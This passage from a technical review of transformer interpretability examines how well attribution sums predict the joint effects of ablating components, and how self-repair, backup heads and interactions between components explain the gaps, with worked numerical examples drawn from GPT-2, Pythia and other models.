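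Liu and Chen's more reliable test restricted later feed-forward units to their natural ranges and checked how much of the intervention's effect remained. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on activity outside those ranges. This is somewhat reassuring about interventions in general, but they replaced one vector at a time, not many components together. Their test was also unreliable when each unit stayed within its natural range and only the combination was unusual.

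Oskin replaces a removed layer with an estimate of its typical effect. For each layer, he fitted a fixed linear map that predicts the outgoing residual stream from the incoming one. On new positions, the maps accounted for a median of 74% of the length of a layer's update. Replacing one layer with its map left the top token unchanged in a median of 92% of predictions.

He then searched for small sets of components that could produce a prediction by themselves, replacing all the others once with zeros and once with the maps. The median set had 16 components with zeros and 18 with the maps, so the sets stayed small even without an empty background. Unlike a constant, however, the maps pass on information about the input. In a quarter of cases, which Oskin excluded, the maps alone produced the predicted token. The comparison also tested which components are enough to produce a token, not whether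 removing a coalition lowers the margin by the same amount against both backgrounds.

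## How well do summed contributions predict joint removals?

Three studies from 2026 compare attribution sums with the results of joint removals. The sums rank groups of components fairly well by how much damage their removal does, but they often overestimate that damage. Other researchers run thousands of random joint removals, fit a score for each component to the results, and add up those scores instead.

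### How much of the predicted loss occurs

Oskin zeroed the top contributors to the predicted token's logit at the last position in his model, which has GPT-2 small's architecture, and reran it. He then divided the fall in that logit by the sum of the removed components' attributions. The result would be 100% if the contributions added up perfectly, but it was 42% for the top 4 components, 50% for the top 16 and 47% for the top 64.

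About half of the predicted loss therefore did not occur, and this share barely changed as the coalition grew sixteenfold. Oskin attributes the shortfall to self-repair by the remaining components, but the final scale probably explains part of it. The predicted token's logit is typically about 12.3 in this model. If a coalition supplies 4.0 of that and removing it lowers the scale by 10%, the logit falls only to 8.3/0.9, or about 9.2, even if no other component responds. That drop is 77% of the predicted 4.0. The scale would have to fall by about 19% to halve the predicted drop by itself.

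As with single heads, the scale matters much less for a margin than for a logit, so the share could be higher than the 42% to 50% that Oskin measured for logits.

A shift shared by all logits can also explain the negative ratio that Oskin found for GPT-2. The predicted token has the highest logit, and that logit is typically about −78, so all tokens share a large negative offset. If an ablation weakens this offset by 5%, every logit rises by about 4, which can outweigh the loss of the removed contributions. The shift doesn't change any margin, so a negative ratio caused by it is not evidence about whether contributions to the margin add up.

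### Predicted and actual flips

An attribution sum can be twice the actual loss and still predict the top token correctly, because the top token changes only when the loss exceeds the margin. Oskin's random removals rarely changed the answer in his own model. In the twelve models from other developers, they changed fewer than 5% of predictions until he removed more than a hundred components.

He then removed much larger sets from these twelve models. He started with the top contributors, added the components that supply their inputs, and continued back through the network. The resulting sets contained 1% to 3% of a model's components, up to 11,114 in Mistral 7B. Removing them changed 97% to 100% of predictions, compared with 1% to 7% for random sets of the same size.

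A prediction usually changes well before the token loses most of its support. In these models, changing the answer typically took removing only 5% to 19% as many top contributors as it takes to supply 90% of the logit. But in up to 14% of a model's predictions, the answer stayed the same even after all the components supplying that 90% were removed. This doesn't necessarily contradict the flip rule, because those components may have supported the runner-up almost as strongly.

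High flip rates show that attribution can identify components that affect the answer. Testing the flip rule also requires predicting whether each removal will change the answer, which Scott did for the two Qwen models. In about 300 contexts per model, Scott zeroed the component with the largest contribution to the predicted token and checked whether the answer changed.

The answer flipped when the rule predicted it would not in only 3 of 300 contexts in one model and 17 of 300 in the other. But when the rule predicted a flip, the original token stayed on top about half the time. *Projective Incidence Calculus* calls this a rescue and attributes it to later components that respond to the removal. Rescues became more common as the margin grew, from 14% of predicted flips at the smallest margins to 61% at the largest. If the real loss is usually smaller than the sum, as in Oskin's model, the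 rule will predict too many flips and rarely miss one.

The figures of 3 and 17 make the rule look more accurate than it is, because they are out of all 300 contexts and not just those where the rule predicted no flip. The removal changed 22% to 26% of the tokens that one of Scott's simple rules would have chosen first, 40% to 48% of those that the rules proposed but did not rank first, and 54% to 61% of composed tokens. Given how common each kind is, about 38% of answers changed in the first model and 45% in the second. If exactly half of the predicted flips failed to occur, the rule predicted "no flip" only about 80 times in the first model, where it was wrong roughly 4% of the time, and about 70 times in the second, where it was wrong roughly 25% of the time.

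On the same assumption, the rule's overall accuracy was about 60%, no better than always predicting "no flip". This estimate is sensitive to the rescue rate. If 40% of predicted flips failed to occur, accuracy would be about 70% to 75%.

The quantities in the rule are nevertheless useful for predicting flips. Scott fitted a statistical model that predicted flips from the margin, the removed component's contribution to it, and whether at least two of the 12 largest contributors ranked the token first. The first two were strong predictors. Leaving out the third made the predictions worse by less than 0.004 nats on average, so a token with several large supporters was no safer than others with the same margin.

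The rule's reported accuracy of 75% to 83% for coalitions is hard to judge, because neither Scott's paper nor the guide gives the coalitions' sizes or the share of removals that changed the answer. An accuracy of 80% would be well above guessing if half of the removals changed the answer, but no better than always predicting a change if 80% of them did.

In Oskin's results, this base rate ranges from at most 5% for random sets to nearly 100% for the top 128 contributors. A convincing test would give the number of correct and incorrect predictions separately for flips and non-flips, and show how these numbers change with the distance between the sum and the margin. Scott's guide lists a general proof of the coalition rule as an open problem.

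### Ranking coalitions by their effects

Li and colleagues tested whether sets of attention heads with larger summed contributions also have larger joint effects. They studied the count effect, their name for the change in Pythia-410M's margin when the number of Bs in the prompt rises from 50 to 150. For each of four letter orders, they sampled 500 sets of heads and summed the changes in the heads' contributions to the margin between the two counts. They then zeroed all the heads in each set together and measured how much the count effect changed.

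They also replaced the heads' outputs at one count with their average outputs at the other, and measured how far this moved the margin. The attribution sums correlated with the effects as follows:

| Letter order | Count effect (logits) | Correlation with zeroing | Correlation with replacement, two directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bs first | 0.24 | 0.92 | 0.85 and 0.88 |
| Cs first | 1.97 | 0.88 | 0.78 and 0.82 |
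| Alternating | 1.66 | 0.91 | 0.81 and 0.84 |
| Random | 3.18 | 0.84 | 0.76 and 0.79 |

For zeroing, a linear fit to the attribution sum accounts for 71% to 85% of the variance between sets (the squared correlations). This is good evidence that attribution carries information about joint effects. But the test is easier than predicting a whole margin, because a head's support for one answer word cancels out of the sum if it is the same at both counts. Errors in predicting the margin also cancel if they are the same at both counts.

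A high correlation is also compatible with a large, consistent error. Suppose the margin is 2.5 and every joint effect is exactly half the attribution sum:

| Coalition | Attribution sum | Joint effect | Predicted flip | Actual flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.5 | No | No |
| 2 | 2.0 | 1.0 | No | No |
| 3 | 3.0 | 1.5 | Yes | No |
| 4 | 4.0 | 2.0 | Yes | No |

The correlation is 1.0, but each actual loss is only half the predicted loss, and the flip rule is wrong for two of the four coalitions. Oskin's ratios near 50% are therefore compatible with the correlations near 0.9 from Li and colleagues, even though the two studies used different models and measures.

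Li and colleagues make the same distinction in a theorem. If the part of the intervention's result that attribution misses never exceeds ε, the attribution sum differs from the joint effect by at most ε. The theorem does not give the size of ε in a real model, and they point out that a correlation cannot establish that bound. How much an error matters also depends on the size of the effect. An error of 0.1 logits is 42% of the count effect when the Bs come first, but 3% when the order is random.

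Attribution worked well for choosing which heads to remove. Li and colleagues ranked heads by how much their contributions changed between the two counts, and compared the top heads with sets of the same size found by searching over joint interventions. Zeroing the top-ranked heads removed 70% to 93% of the count effect, while zeroing the sets from the search removed 66% to 92%. The search did better only when the score also included how well replacing the heads' outputs reproduced the effect.

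The attribution ranking had a combined score of 1.35 to 1.88, out of a maximum of 2. In all four letter orders, this was 0.02 to 0.09 higher than the score of a ranking based on separate interventions on single heads. Attribution from intact runs therefore produced slightly better coalitions than single-head tests did, although the joint effects still had to be measured.

### Fitting a sum to joint removals

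An experimenter can also find scores that add up well by fitting them to joint removals. Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, call their version of this method COAR, for "component attribution via regression". For a single input it has three steps:

1. Ablate a random set containing a fixed share of the components, such as 5%, and record the margin.
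2. Repeat this many thousands of times with new random sets.
3. Use linear regression to find the constant a and the scores w_j that best predict the recorded margins.

The fitted model is

predicted margin = a − (sum of w_j over the removed set)

Regression chooses the numbers that minimise the average squared error. The formula has the same form as the attribution prediction, but w_j and D_j measure different things. If each component is missing at random, independently of the others, w_j is the average margin with component j present minus the average margin with it missing. In both averages, some of the other components are missing too. The three ways of predicting a joint effect by addition compare as follows:

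| | What one component's number measures | Runs needed for one input |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution sum | Its contribution in the intact model | One |
| Sum of single effects | The loss when it alone is missing | One intact run and one per component |
| Fitted sum | Its average loss when random others are also missing | Tens of thousands |

Shah and colleagues tested COAR mainly on image classifiers, where it predicts the margin, defined as the correct class's logit minus the highest other logit. One classifier was a ResNet-18, a convolutional network with 2,306 filters as its components. They fitted the scores to 50,000 trials, each removing a random 10% of the filters (about 231). On new random sets of the same size, the correlation between predicted and actual margins averaged 0.74. It fell to 0.70 when they removed 12.5% of the filters and to 0.68 at 15%.

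In a larger network, a ResNet-50 with 22,720 filters, Shah and colleagues removed 5% of the filters at a time, or about 1,136. The fitted scores reached a correlation of 0.65. The best alternative, adding up the effects of ablating each filter alone, reached only 0.34, so it predicted these joint removals poorly. Shah and colleagues compared COAR with single ablations and gradient-based estimates but not with DLA, so the result doesn't show that fitting beats an attribution sum in a language model. They also applied COAR to GPT-2 on short stories and to Phi-2 on yes-or-no questions, and report that the scores were predictive there too.

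With enough data, a regression finds the fixed set of scores with the smallest average squared error on the kind of removals it was fitted on, so its accuracy estimates how additive the model's response is. Correlations of 0.74 and 0.65 mean that the summed scores account for 55% and 42% of the variation in the margin. Some of the rest is estimation error, since the ResNet-50 regression estimated 22,720 scores from 100,000 removals, but some probably comes from interactions between components.

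Imperfect scores can still help identify useful groups of components to ablate. Shah and colleagues used them to find filters that matter for one class of images but little for the others. Ablating eight of the ResNet-50's filters lowered its accuracy on pictures of chain-link fences from 66% to 20% without reducing its overall accuracy. In a network trained to mistake any picture with a small blue square for an aeroplane, ablating 25 filters raised accuracy on pictures with the square from 37% to 84%.

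The fit was closer in a study of ten transformers that answer questions about pictures. In *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision–Language Models*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025) asked each model to name the main object in a photograph. They ablated a head by replacing what it took from the image with average values, so it could still pass on information from the text. They adapted COAR to predict the correct word's logit, relative to the average logit across the vocabulary, from which heads were left intact.

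In every model, the fitted sum explained more than 77% of the variation on average, with a correlation above 0.88. Ablating heads one at a time revealed much less. In 80% of cases in LLaVA-1.5-7B, no single head accounted for more than 5% of the logit difference. Kim and colleagues suggest that other heads compensate when only one is missing.

### Why a good fit does not show independence

A fitted sum can be accurate on average even when some components depend strongly on one another. Suppose 20 heads each add 0.5 to a margin, regardless of which other heads are removed. Head A adds 2.0, and head B adds 2.0 only when A is removed. The intact margin is 12.0. Removing A or B alone does not change the margin, but removing both lowers it by 2.0.

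An experimenter now fits a sum to random removals in which each head is missing 10% of the time. A and B are both missing in only 1% of these runs, so the regression gives them scores of just 0.2 each. With each head missing half the time, the scores rise to 1.0:

| Removed | Actual fall | Attribution sum | Fit with 10% missing | Fit with 50% missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.0 | 2.0 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
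| B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| A and B | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.4 | 2.0 |
| Two ordinary heads | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The first fit explains 93% of the variation in the margin, even though it predicts only a fifth of the loss from removing A and B together. This is because most of the variation comes from the ordinary heads, whose effects the fit predicts exactly. The second fit explains about 88% and predicts the joint loss correctly, but it wrongly predicts a loss of 1.0 when either head is removed alone. No fixed pair of scores for A and B can match the results of removing A, removing B, and removing both.

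The scores for A and B also depend on how many heads the experimenter removes, even though the model is the same, whereas attribution scores do not. In this example, attribution correctly predicts the joint loss but overestimates the loss from removing A alone. The example favours attribution because B's response is the only interaction and the coalition includes B.

Random removals can miss a dependence between components that removing a carefully chosen set would reveal. If an experimenter removes 5% of the components at random, any particular pair is missing together in about one run in 400, and any particular group of three in about one in 8,000. An interaction that appears only when the whole pair or trio is missing therefore has little effect on the average error, but it could determine the result when someone removes those components on purpose.

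Kim and colleagues found signs of this in their own models. They first ablated all heads and counted how many they had to restore, in order of their fitted scores, for the logit to reach 80% of its normal level. They then counted how many top heads they had to ablate in the intact model to bring the logit below 20%. They had to ablate many more heads than they had to restore, and the gap grew with model size.

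If contributions added exactly, the two numbers would be practically equal. Kim and colleagues rescaled the logit to 0 with every head ablated and 1 with every head intact. Under exact addition, removing a set of heads that produced 0.8 by itself would leave 0.2. In the real models, the remaining heads produced more than that, which Kim and colleagues take as a sign of redundancy. So although the summed contributions explained more than 77% of the variation, they failed to predict how many of the top heads had to be removed.

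### Additive models of the input

Attribution methods also commonly assign additive scores to input tokens, with each score meant to show how much a token moved the prediction. In *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models*, Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues (2025) prove that transformers are structurally unable to represent the linear or additive models on which many of these methods are based.

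Contributions can fail to add up because an attention head averages what it reads. Suppose one word by itself produces log odds of 2.0 and another produces 1.0. If a single head gives them equal weight, the two words together produce 1.5, while an additive model predicts 3.0. Adding the second word lowers the log odds from 2.0 to 1.5, even though that word supports the same answer.

Leemann and colleagues propose an alternative called SLALOM (Softmax-Linked Additive Log Odds Model), which gives each token two scores. The token's value is the direction and strength of its support, and its importance determines its weight relative to the other tokens. An earlier version of the paper, *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models* (2024), reports that SLALOM described the outputs of DistilBERT, BERT and GPT-2 on synthetic data more accurately than an additive model with 15 times as many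 parameters.

The theorem is about input tokens, not components. Deleting a word changes the attention weights on the remaining words, so a word has no fixed contribution across texts. A DLA sum uses the attention weights already computed for a single text, so the theorem does not make the sum any less exact.

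## Why does the rest of the model make up for what was removed?

Removing a group of components often lowers the logit of the model's original answer by much less than the sum of their contributions. The final scale explains part of the difference. The rest comes from later components, which read a changed residual stream and write different outputs that tend to favour the original answer. Researchers call this self-repair. Part of the effect occurs only because the removed component had caused later components to counteract it, and they stop when it is gone, so the name can wrongly suggest a safety mechanism.

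### Self-repair and spare support

Rushing and Nanda measure self-repair by comparing a component's direct effect with its total effect. With both effects counted as falls in the margin, their definition becomes

self-repair = direct effect − total effect

Here the direct effect is the component's DLA, and the total effect is how much the margin actually falls in the rerun. If a head adds 0.5 to the margin and removing it lowers the margin by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. A negative value for a head that supports the answer means that later components contributed less to the margin without it, which Rushing and Nanda treat as breakage.

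A prediction can also survive a removal without any self-repair, because it had more support than it needed. Take three invented models in which "Mary" leads by 3.0 and head A supplies 2.0 of that. They differ in what a second head, B, does:

| | B's contribution | B's contribution without A | Fall without A | Self-repair | Fall without A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spare support | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 4.0 |
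| Backup | 0.0 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| Lost opposition | −1.5 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

"Mary" stays ahead in all three models when A is removed. In the spare-support model, B was already active and doesn't change, so the contributions add up exactly. The backup and lost-opposition models each lose only 0.5, so removing A alone can't distinguish them. Removing both heads can, because the backup model then loses B's compensation as well, whereas the lost-opposition model loses nothing further.

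### From backup heads to the Hydra effect

Wang and colleagues came across self-repair in 2022 while studying the IOI task. After they ablated the three name movers, GPT-2 small still gave "Mary" a higher logit than the other name, because other late heads started copying "Mary". The researchers identified eight of these heads and called them backup name movers.

A year later, McGrath and colleagues found the same behaviour in factual recall when they ablated whole attention layers. Another layer compensated for the missing one, which they called the Hydra effect after the monster that grows new heads. The effect appeared even in models trained without dropout, a method that encourages redundancy by switching off random parts of a network during training.

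Both studies used narrow sets of prompts. Rushing and Nanda therefore ablated single heads on a million tokens of ordinary training text, replacing each head's output with its output on unrelated text. In Pythia-1B, many late heads had total effects smaller than their direct effects, and other model families showed the same pattern. The repair was usually partial, but it ranged across tokens from almost nothing to more than the head had contributed. When it exceeded the head's contribution, the right token's logit rose after the ablation. For some heads with large direct effects, the size of the contribution hardly predicted how far the logit fell. An experimenter therefore can't correct an attribution sum by multiplying it by a fixed repair rate.

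### How the lost margin comes back

Backup heads are the most intuitive way the model compensates. One explanation for them, which Rushing and Nanda call the iterative inference hypothesis, is that each layer refines a draft answer in the residual stream. Several heads can make the same refinement, and the first to make it leaves a signal that it has been made. If an experimenter removes that head, the signal is absent and a later head makes the refinement instead.

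Some evidence supports this hypothesis. On ordinary text, the backup name movers sometimes copy names without ablation. They also start copying names in the IOI task if they receive the residual stream that the name movers normally read. One head in GPT-2 medium contributes less when its own output is added to its input, as if the job were already done. But the hypothesis doesn't fit every component. Rushing and Nanda saw no clear self-repair for heads that attend to the previous token or copy repeated sequences, though they describe this observation as anecdotal.

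A second group of heads, called negative heads, opposes whatever earlier layers have promoted. When the name movers in the IOI task are removed, the negative heads have less to suppress, so they subtract less. McDougall and colleagues explained part of the IOI backup behaviour this way in 2023.

Feed-forward layers can also erase part of a head's output, as later attention heads did in GELU-4L, and this erasure stops when the head is removed. Rushing and Nanda call this anti-erasure, and they traced much of it to a few units in the last feed-forward layer. In Llama-7B, the most active unit made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases they examined. But the units involved change with the text. For one head in Pythia-160M, no unit ranked in the top ten for compensation on more than 16% of tokens. Many other units changed slightly in both directions, and these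 changes largely cancelled out.

Erasure may be much more common than these cases suggest. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared the outputs of neighbouring layers on about 100,000 tokens without removing anything. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, each layer's output tended to point partly against the previous layer's, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. If the two outputs are equally long, the second layer cancels a fifth of the first one's output. The pattern is learned during training. In OLMo 7B, it was absent 5% of the way through and had begun to appear by 21%. When Patrawala and colleagues changed the strength of a layer's output, the next layer's correction changed roughly in proportion.

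A layer that corrects in proportion will correct less when there is less to correct, so removing a layer from these models should trigger anti-erasure. It is less clear how much this matters for a margin, because the cosine compares whole output vectors, not the small part of each that favours one token over another, and because the effect is strongest in the first two thirds of the layers, whose direct contributions are usually small. GPT-2 doesn't show the pattern, so the pattern can't explain self-repair in the IOI task.

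The last way the model compensates is through the final scale. Rushing and Nanda limited each token's share to between 0 and 100% and roughly estimated that rescaling restored about 30% of a head's direct effect on the right token's logit. The figure should be lower for margins, which are usually much smaller than the logits.

### Three heads that look additive

*Conditional Co-Ablation* gives the most complete account of self-repair in a single circuit. The researchers zeroed GPT-2 small's three name movers on 96 IOI prompts, repeated the experiment with four random samples of prompts, and recorded where the margin came from before and after. In the following table, the fourth row is what remains of the margin after subtracting all the heads:

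| Source | Intact model | Name movers removed |
|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | 2.519 | 0 |
| Eight documented backups | 0.567 | 1.680 |
| Other 133 heads | −0.773 | 0.392 |
| Feed-forward layers, embeddings and constants | 0.261 | 0.218 |
| Margin | 2.574 | 2.290 |

The name movers supplied almost the entire margin, so attribution predicts that removing them would leave a near tie. But the margin fell by only 0.28, about a ninth of the predicted loss. The backups' contribution roughly tripled, which restored 1.1. The other 133 heads restored slightly more, about 1.2, because their net contribution changed from negative to positive. Some of that change probably came from the negative heads. When the researchers ranked heads by how much their direct contribution rose, one of the two negative heads repeatedly appeared in the top eight.

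The experiment also compared the effects of removing heads one at a time with those of removing them together. Adding the attribution sums from the first table gives all three quantities:

| Heads removed | Attribution sum | Sum of single effects | Joint effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | 2.52 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Eight backups | 0.57 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All eleven | 3.09 | 0.67 | 1.30 |

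Repair hides most of a name mover's contribution even when only that head is removed. Each of the three heads supplies 0.84 on average, but removing one causes an average drop of only 0.10. The three separate drops add up to 0.30, close to the 0.28 drop from removing all three heads together. This agreement shows only that repair hides about the same share in both cases, not that the heads act separately, and the small drops don't mean that the heads matter little.

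The effects of removing heads can add up despite compensation if the compensation is proportional to the loss. If other components restore 88% of whatever is missing, removing heads that contribute 1.0, 0.8 and 0.7 lowers the total by 0.12, 0.10 and 0.08 separately and by 0.30 together. The real backups behave roughly like this. When the researchers weakened the name movers in four equal steps, the length of the backups' outputs rose by 3.8%, 7.7%, 11.4% and 15.0%.

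The dependence appears only when the experimenter removes the backups as well. Removing the eight backups lowers the logit difference between "Mary" and "John" by 0.30 when the name movers are present and by a further 1.02 when they are missing. The joint effect of all eleven heads is nearly twice the sum of their single effects, while the effects of random sets of the same size were roughly additive. This joint effect, 1.30, is only 42% of the attribution sum. With all eleven heads removed, attribution predicts that "John" wins by about 0.5, but "Mary" stays ahead by 1.27 on average, so other components compensate even without the documented backups.

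### Finding backups by removing heads twice

The researchers then tested whether they could find the backups without knowing them in advance. Their method needs a list of main heads, in this case the name movers, and gives every other head a score:

score = size of the head's effect when the main heads are missing − size of its effect in the intact model

To measure an effect's size, the method records how ablating the head changes each logit. It then takes the variance of these changes, weighting each token by its probability in the intact model. A change that all logits share doesn't count, because its variance is zero. Suppose "Mary" and "John" each have probability 0.5. If ablating a head lowers the "Mary" logit by 0.2 and raises the "John" logit by 0.2, the size is 0.04. If both changes grow to 0.6 once the main heads are missing, the size is 0.36 and the score is 0.32. The calculation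 doesn't use the right answer, so it can also detect repair that affects tokens other than the two names.

The subtraction filters out heads that matter equally in both conditions. This is useful because, as the researchers prove, a perfectly dormant backup can look identical to an irrelevant head in the intact model. They also prove that the change in a head's effect captures all its interactions with the removed heads.

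When the 141 remaining heads were ranked by this score, a randomly chosen documented backup had a 0.941 probability of ranking above a randomly chosen other head. Using only the effects measured after the removal gave a probability of 0.758, so the comparison with the intact model accounts for much of the success. Even so, only four of the eight documented backups were in the top eight, and six were in the top twenty.

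To check whether removing any three heads would activate the same backups, the researchers searched 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth, effect on the margin and overall effect on the output. On new prompts, scores based on these sets had an average detection figure of about 0.40, which is below chance. The backups therefore respond specifically to the loss of the name movers. The method also worked with an incomplete list, as supplying only one name mover still gave 0.94, but adding four unrelated heads to the correct list lowered the figure to 0.74.

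Rescaling doesn't explain the result either. The researchers repeated the ablations with every normalisation scale fixed at its value in the intact model. The backups kept 81% of their growth, the average growth of the other heads fell below zero, and the detection figure rose to 0.983. Rescaling had mostly added noise by increasing the effects of unrelated heads.

Ablations aren't strictly necessary for finding these particular backups, because the IOI backups aren't completely dormant. Measuring how closely each head's activity tracks the name movers' in the intact model gave 0.93, and measuring how strongly each head attends to "Mary" gave 0.96. These measurements can show that a head resembles the name movers, but not that it takes over from them.

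### Does the backups' response cause the repair?

A head's contribution could grow after an ablation without causing the repair. To test this, the researchers removed the name movers, froze the eight backups at their outputs from the intact model, and measured the margin again. The margin fell by a further 0.57, which shows that the backups' response causes part of the repair. Freezing should undo most of the 1.1 that the backups had gained, so the remaining components probably made up for some of this second loss too.

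Freezing other sets of eight heads shows how much of the repair lies outside the documented backups:

| Heads frozen after removing the name movers | Documented backups among them | Further fall in margin |
|---|---|---|
| Documented backups | 8 | 0.57 |
| Top eight by the conditional score | 4 | 0.90 |
| Top eight by activity in step with the name movers | 3 | 1.97 |
| Top eight by a gradient method on the intact model | 0 | 1.36 |
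| Random heads (average) | 0.25 | 0.27 |

The gradient method's set contains no documented backups, yet freezing it causes a drop more than twice as large as freezing all eight of them does. This fits the first table, where heads outside the documented set supplied about half the recovery. The list of eight therefore covers heads that copy the name when the name movers can't, but leaves out many of the heads that help keep "Mary" ahead.

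The heads chosen by the conditional score also have somewhat different effects from the documented backups. After removing the name movers, the researchers removed either the documented backups or the top eight heads by score. The two margins differed by 0.99 on average, compared with 1.24 when random heads were used in place of the top eight. This is a modest improvement, but the full output distributions matched much better than they did with random heads.

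### Weaker results beyond the IOI backups

No other circuit has a documented list of backups, so the researchers used freezing to measure repair elsewhere. They removed four kinds of heads from GPT-2 small, each with three prompt formats, and tested whether the conditional score predicted how much each remaining head contributed to the repair. The rank correlation was positive in 11 of 12 cases but averaged only 0.12. It averaged about 0.2 for name movers and for induction heads, which copy repeated sequences, 0.07 for S-inhibition heads, and 0.03 for heads that detect repeated tokens. The score is therefore weakly related to repair in general, but it would be a poor guide to individual heads.

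The researchers also tested eight other models, with up to 8 billion parameters, on copying repeated sequences. In each model, they removed the four strongest induction heads together with ten more heads chosen by score. In all eight models, this did more damage than removing the same four with ten random heads. But in three of them, removing the next ten induction heads instead did even more damage. Averaged over model families, removing the heads chosen by score did 6.7 times as much damage as removing random heads, and removing those chosen by a gradient method, which selects heads without removing any, did 6.9 times as much. Both averages depend heavily on one Qwen model, where each ratio was about 22.

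### A few backups or hundreds of small changes?

Scott reports repair that seems to have no identifiable source. The two Qwen models still predicted the original token after about half of the removals that should have changed the answer. The final scale can't explain these cases, because the readout has no constant term and rescaling alone can't reverse a margin, so later components must have changed their outputs.

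To find the components responsible, Scott repeated the successful rescues while also removing one later block at a time. In 18% to 34% of rescues, the token survived whichever later block was removed. Removing a single head undid a rescue only about 4% of the time. Scott compares this with the inverse of the participation ratio, 2.5% to 2.8%, which is roughly the influence each source would have if all effective contributors shared the repair equally. Scott concludes that the repair is diffuse and that no single component could be switched off to prevent it.

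The figures for blocks are less clear than this conclusion suggests. In most rescues, removing at least one block did change the answer. That block may have compensated for the earlier removal, or it may have supported the token all along, and losing that support as well was enough to change the answer. Freezing the block at its output from the intact model would separate the two explanations, because the block would keep its normal contribution but could not respond to the removal.

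Removing heads one at a time also can't distinguish hundreds of small changes from the work of a small group of backup heads. In the IOI task, once the name movers are removed, removing a single backup head lowers the margin by 0.10 on average. The remaining margin is 2.29, so removing a typical backup head wouldn't change the answer, and Scott's test would have classified this repair as diffuse too. Measuring the backup heads' combined effect requires removing or freezing them as a group.

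The two accounts may therefore be closer than they appear. *Conditional Co-Ablation* averages over prompts with the same structure, where the same heads have the same role each time, while Scott's contexts are ordinary text. Rushing and Nanda found that different units do the repair on different prompts, which suggests that repair could involve a few components on each prompt and still look diffuse across many prompts. Even in the IOI task, about half of the recovery came from heads outside the documented group.

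Direct comparisons support Scott's finding that a token with several large supporters is no more likely to remain the prediction after a removal than others with the same margin. When a head that ranked the predicted token first was removed, answers with small margins changed 90% of the time if no other large contributor ranked that token first and 80% of the time if at least one did. With large margins, the order reversed, at 4% and 21%. Scott's finding is expected if the other supporters' contributions don't change after the removal, because the margin already includes them.

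### When a group matters far more than its members

Larger groups can also be nearly indispensable even when some of their members seem unimportant. Self-repair can produce this result, but so can spare support if the experimenter measures loss or accuracy.

Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, found such a group from the weights alone. (This is a different Wang from the lead author of the IOI study.) The method measures how well the directions that one head writes to match those that another head reads from, and then groups strongly linked heads. One group of 30 heads in GPT-2 small contained all five of the model's main induction heads. To test it, Wang gave the model 128 random tokens followed by an exact copy, and measured how much lower the loss was on the copy. Mean ablation reduced this advantage as follows:

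| Heads ablated | Number of heads | Share of the copying advantage lost |
|---|---|---|
| Main induction heads | 5 | 60.8% |
| One previous-token head | 1 | 1.9% |
| Remaining heads in the group | 24 | 13.5% |
| Previous-token head and remaining heads | 25 | 72.9% |
| Whole group | 30 | 94.7% |

Ablating random sets matched to the whole group by layer removed a median of 1.9%. The losses from ablating the previous-token head and the 24 remaining heads separately add up to 15.4%, but ablating them together removes 72.9%, so each part can evidently make up for the loss of the other. By contrast, the separate losses for the main induction heads and the other 25 add up to 133.7%, more than the joint loss of 94.7%. This is probably because copying takes two steps. Earlier heads record which token came before each position, and induction heads use that record to find what to copy. Breaking either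 step stops the copying, so the two losses overlap. Whether a group's joint effect exceeds the sum of its parts can therefore depend on how the experimenter divides the group.

The five main induction heads matter even less in some larger models. In GPT-2 medium, ablating them removed only 4.7% of the advantage, while ablating the whole group of 47 heads removed 93.4%. Ablating random sets of heads removed 2.0%. In GPT-Neo, random sets removed 64% to 97%, so the similar result there is not evidence that the group is special.

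Wang attributes these results to redundancy but didn't measure whether the remaining heads changed their outputs. The results may have occurred without any such change. Suppose two heads each add 4.0 to a margin of 8.0, and neither head's output changes when the other is removed. With only two possible tokens, the loss is 0.0003 in the intact model, 0.018 without one head and 0.69 without both. Removing both heads raises the loss by about 19 times the sum of the separate rises, even though their contributions to the margin add exactly.

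Ablating components one at a time can also understate their joint effect on accuracy. In *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, Ye (2026) trained ten small transformers, each with four layers of four heads, to sort lists of numbers. Some components had large gradients, which are often taken as a sign of importance, but ablating one of them alone lowered accuracy by only 3.1 percentage points on average. Ablating them together lowered it by 43.8 points. In one model, removing these components individually slightly improved accuracy, but removing them together reduced it from 73% to zero.

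Ye describes the joint damage as 14 times what the individual results predict, but that figure compares the joint effect with the average single effect. An additive prediction would use the sum of the single effects. Across the ten models, 35 attention heads met Ye's criterion, an average of 3.5 per model. If each joint run removed all of a model's qualifying heads, the single effects would total about 11 points on average, and the joint effect would be about four times as large. The results also varied widely between models. In one, the average single loss was 9 points and the joint loss was only 14, less than the 18 points an additive prediction would give for just two heads.

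Ye concludes that the components compensate for one another. But a sorted list counts as correct only if every number is right, so accuracy can stay high while the margins shrink, then drop sharply when several margins cross zero. To show compensation, an experimenter would have to record the remaining components' contributions before and after each removal, as *Conditional Co-Ablation* did for the name movers. These measurements would still miss spare capacity further upstream. A previous-token head, for example, has almost no direct effect on the answer, whether or not another head can replace it.

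## How are interactions between components measured?

The joint effect of GPT-2 small's three name movers and eight backups exceeds the sum of their individual effects by 0.63, but this difference doesn't show which heads depend on which. To find out, researchers compare the joint effects of smaller groups, starting with pairs.

### Pairs of components

Write E(A) for the single effect of component A, and E(A, B) for the joint effect of A and B. The interaction between them is

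I(A, B) = E(A, B) − E(A) − E(B)

This is also the change in B's effect once A is removed, because removing B after A has an effect of E(A, B) − E(A). The interaction is positive if the joint effect is larger than the sum of the single effects and negative if it is smaller.

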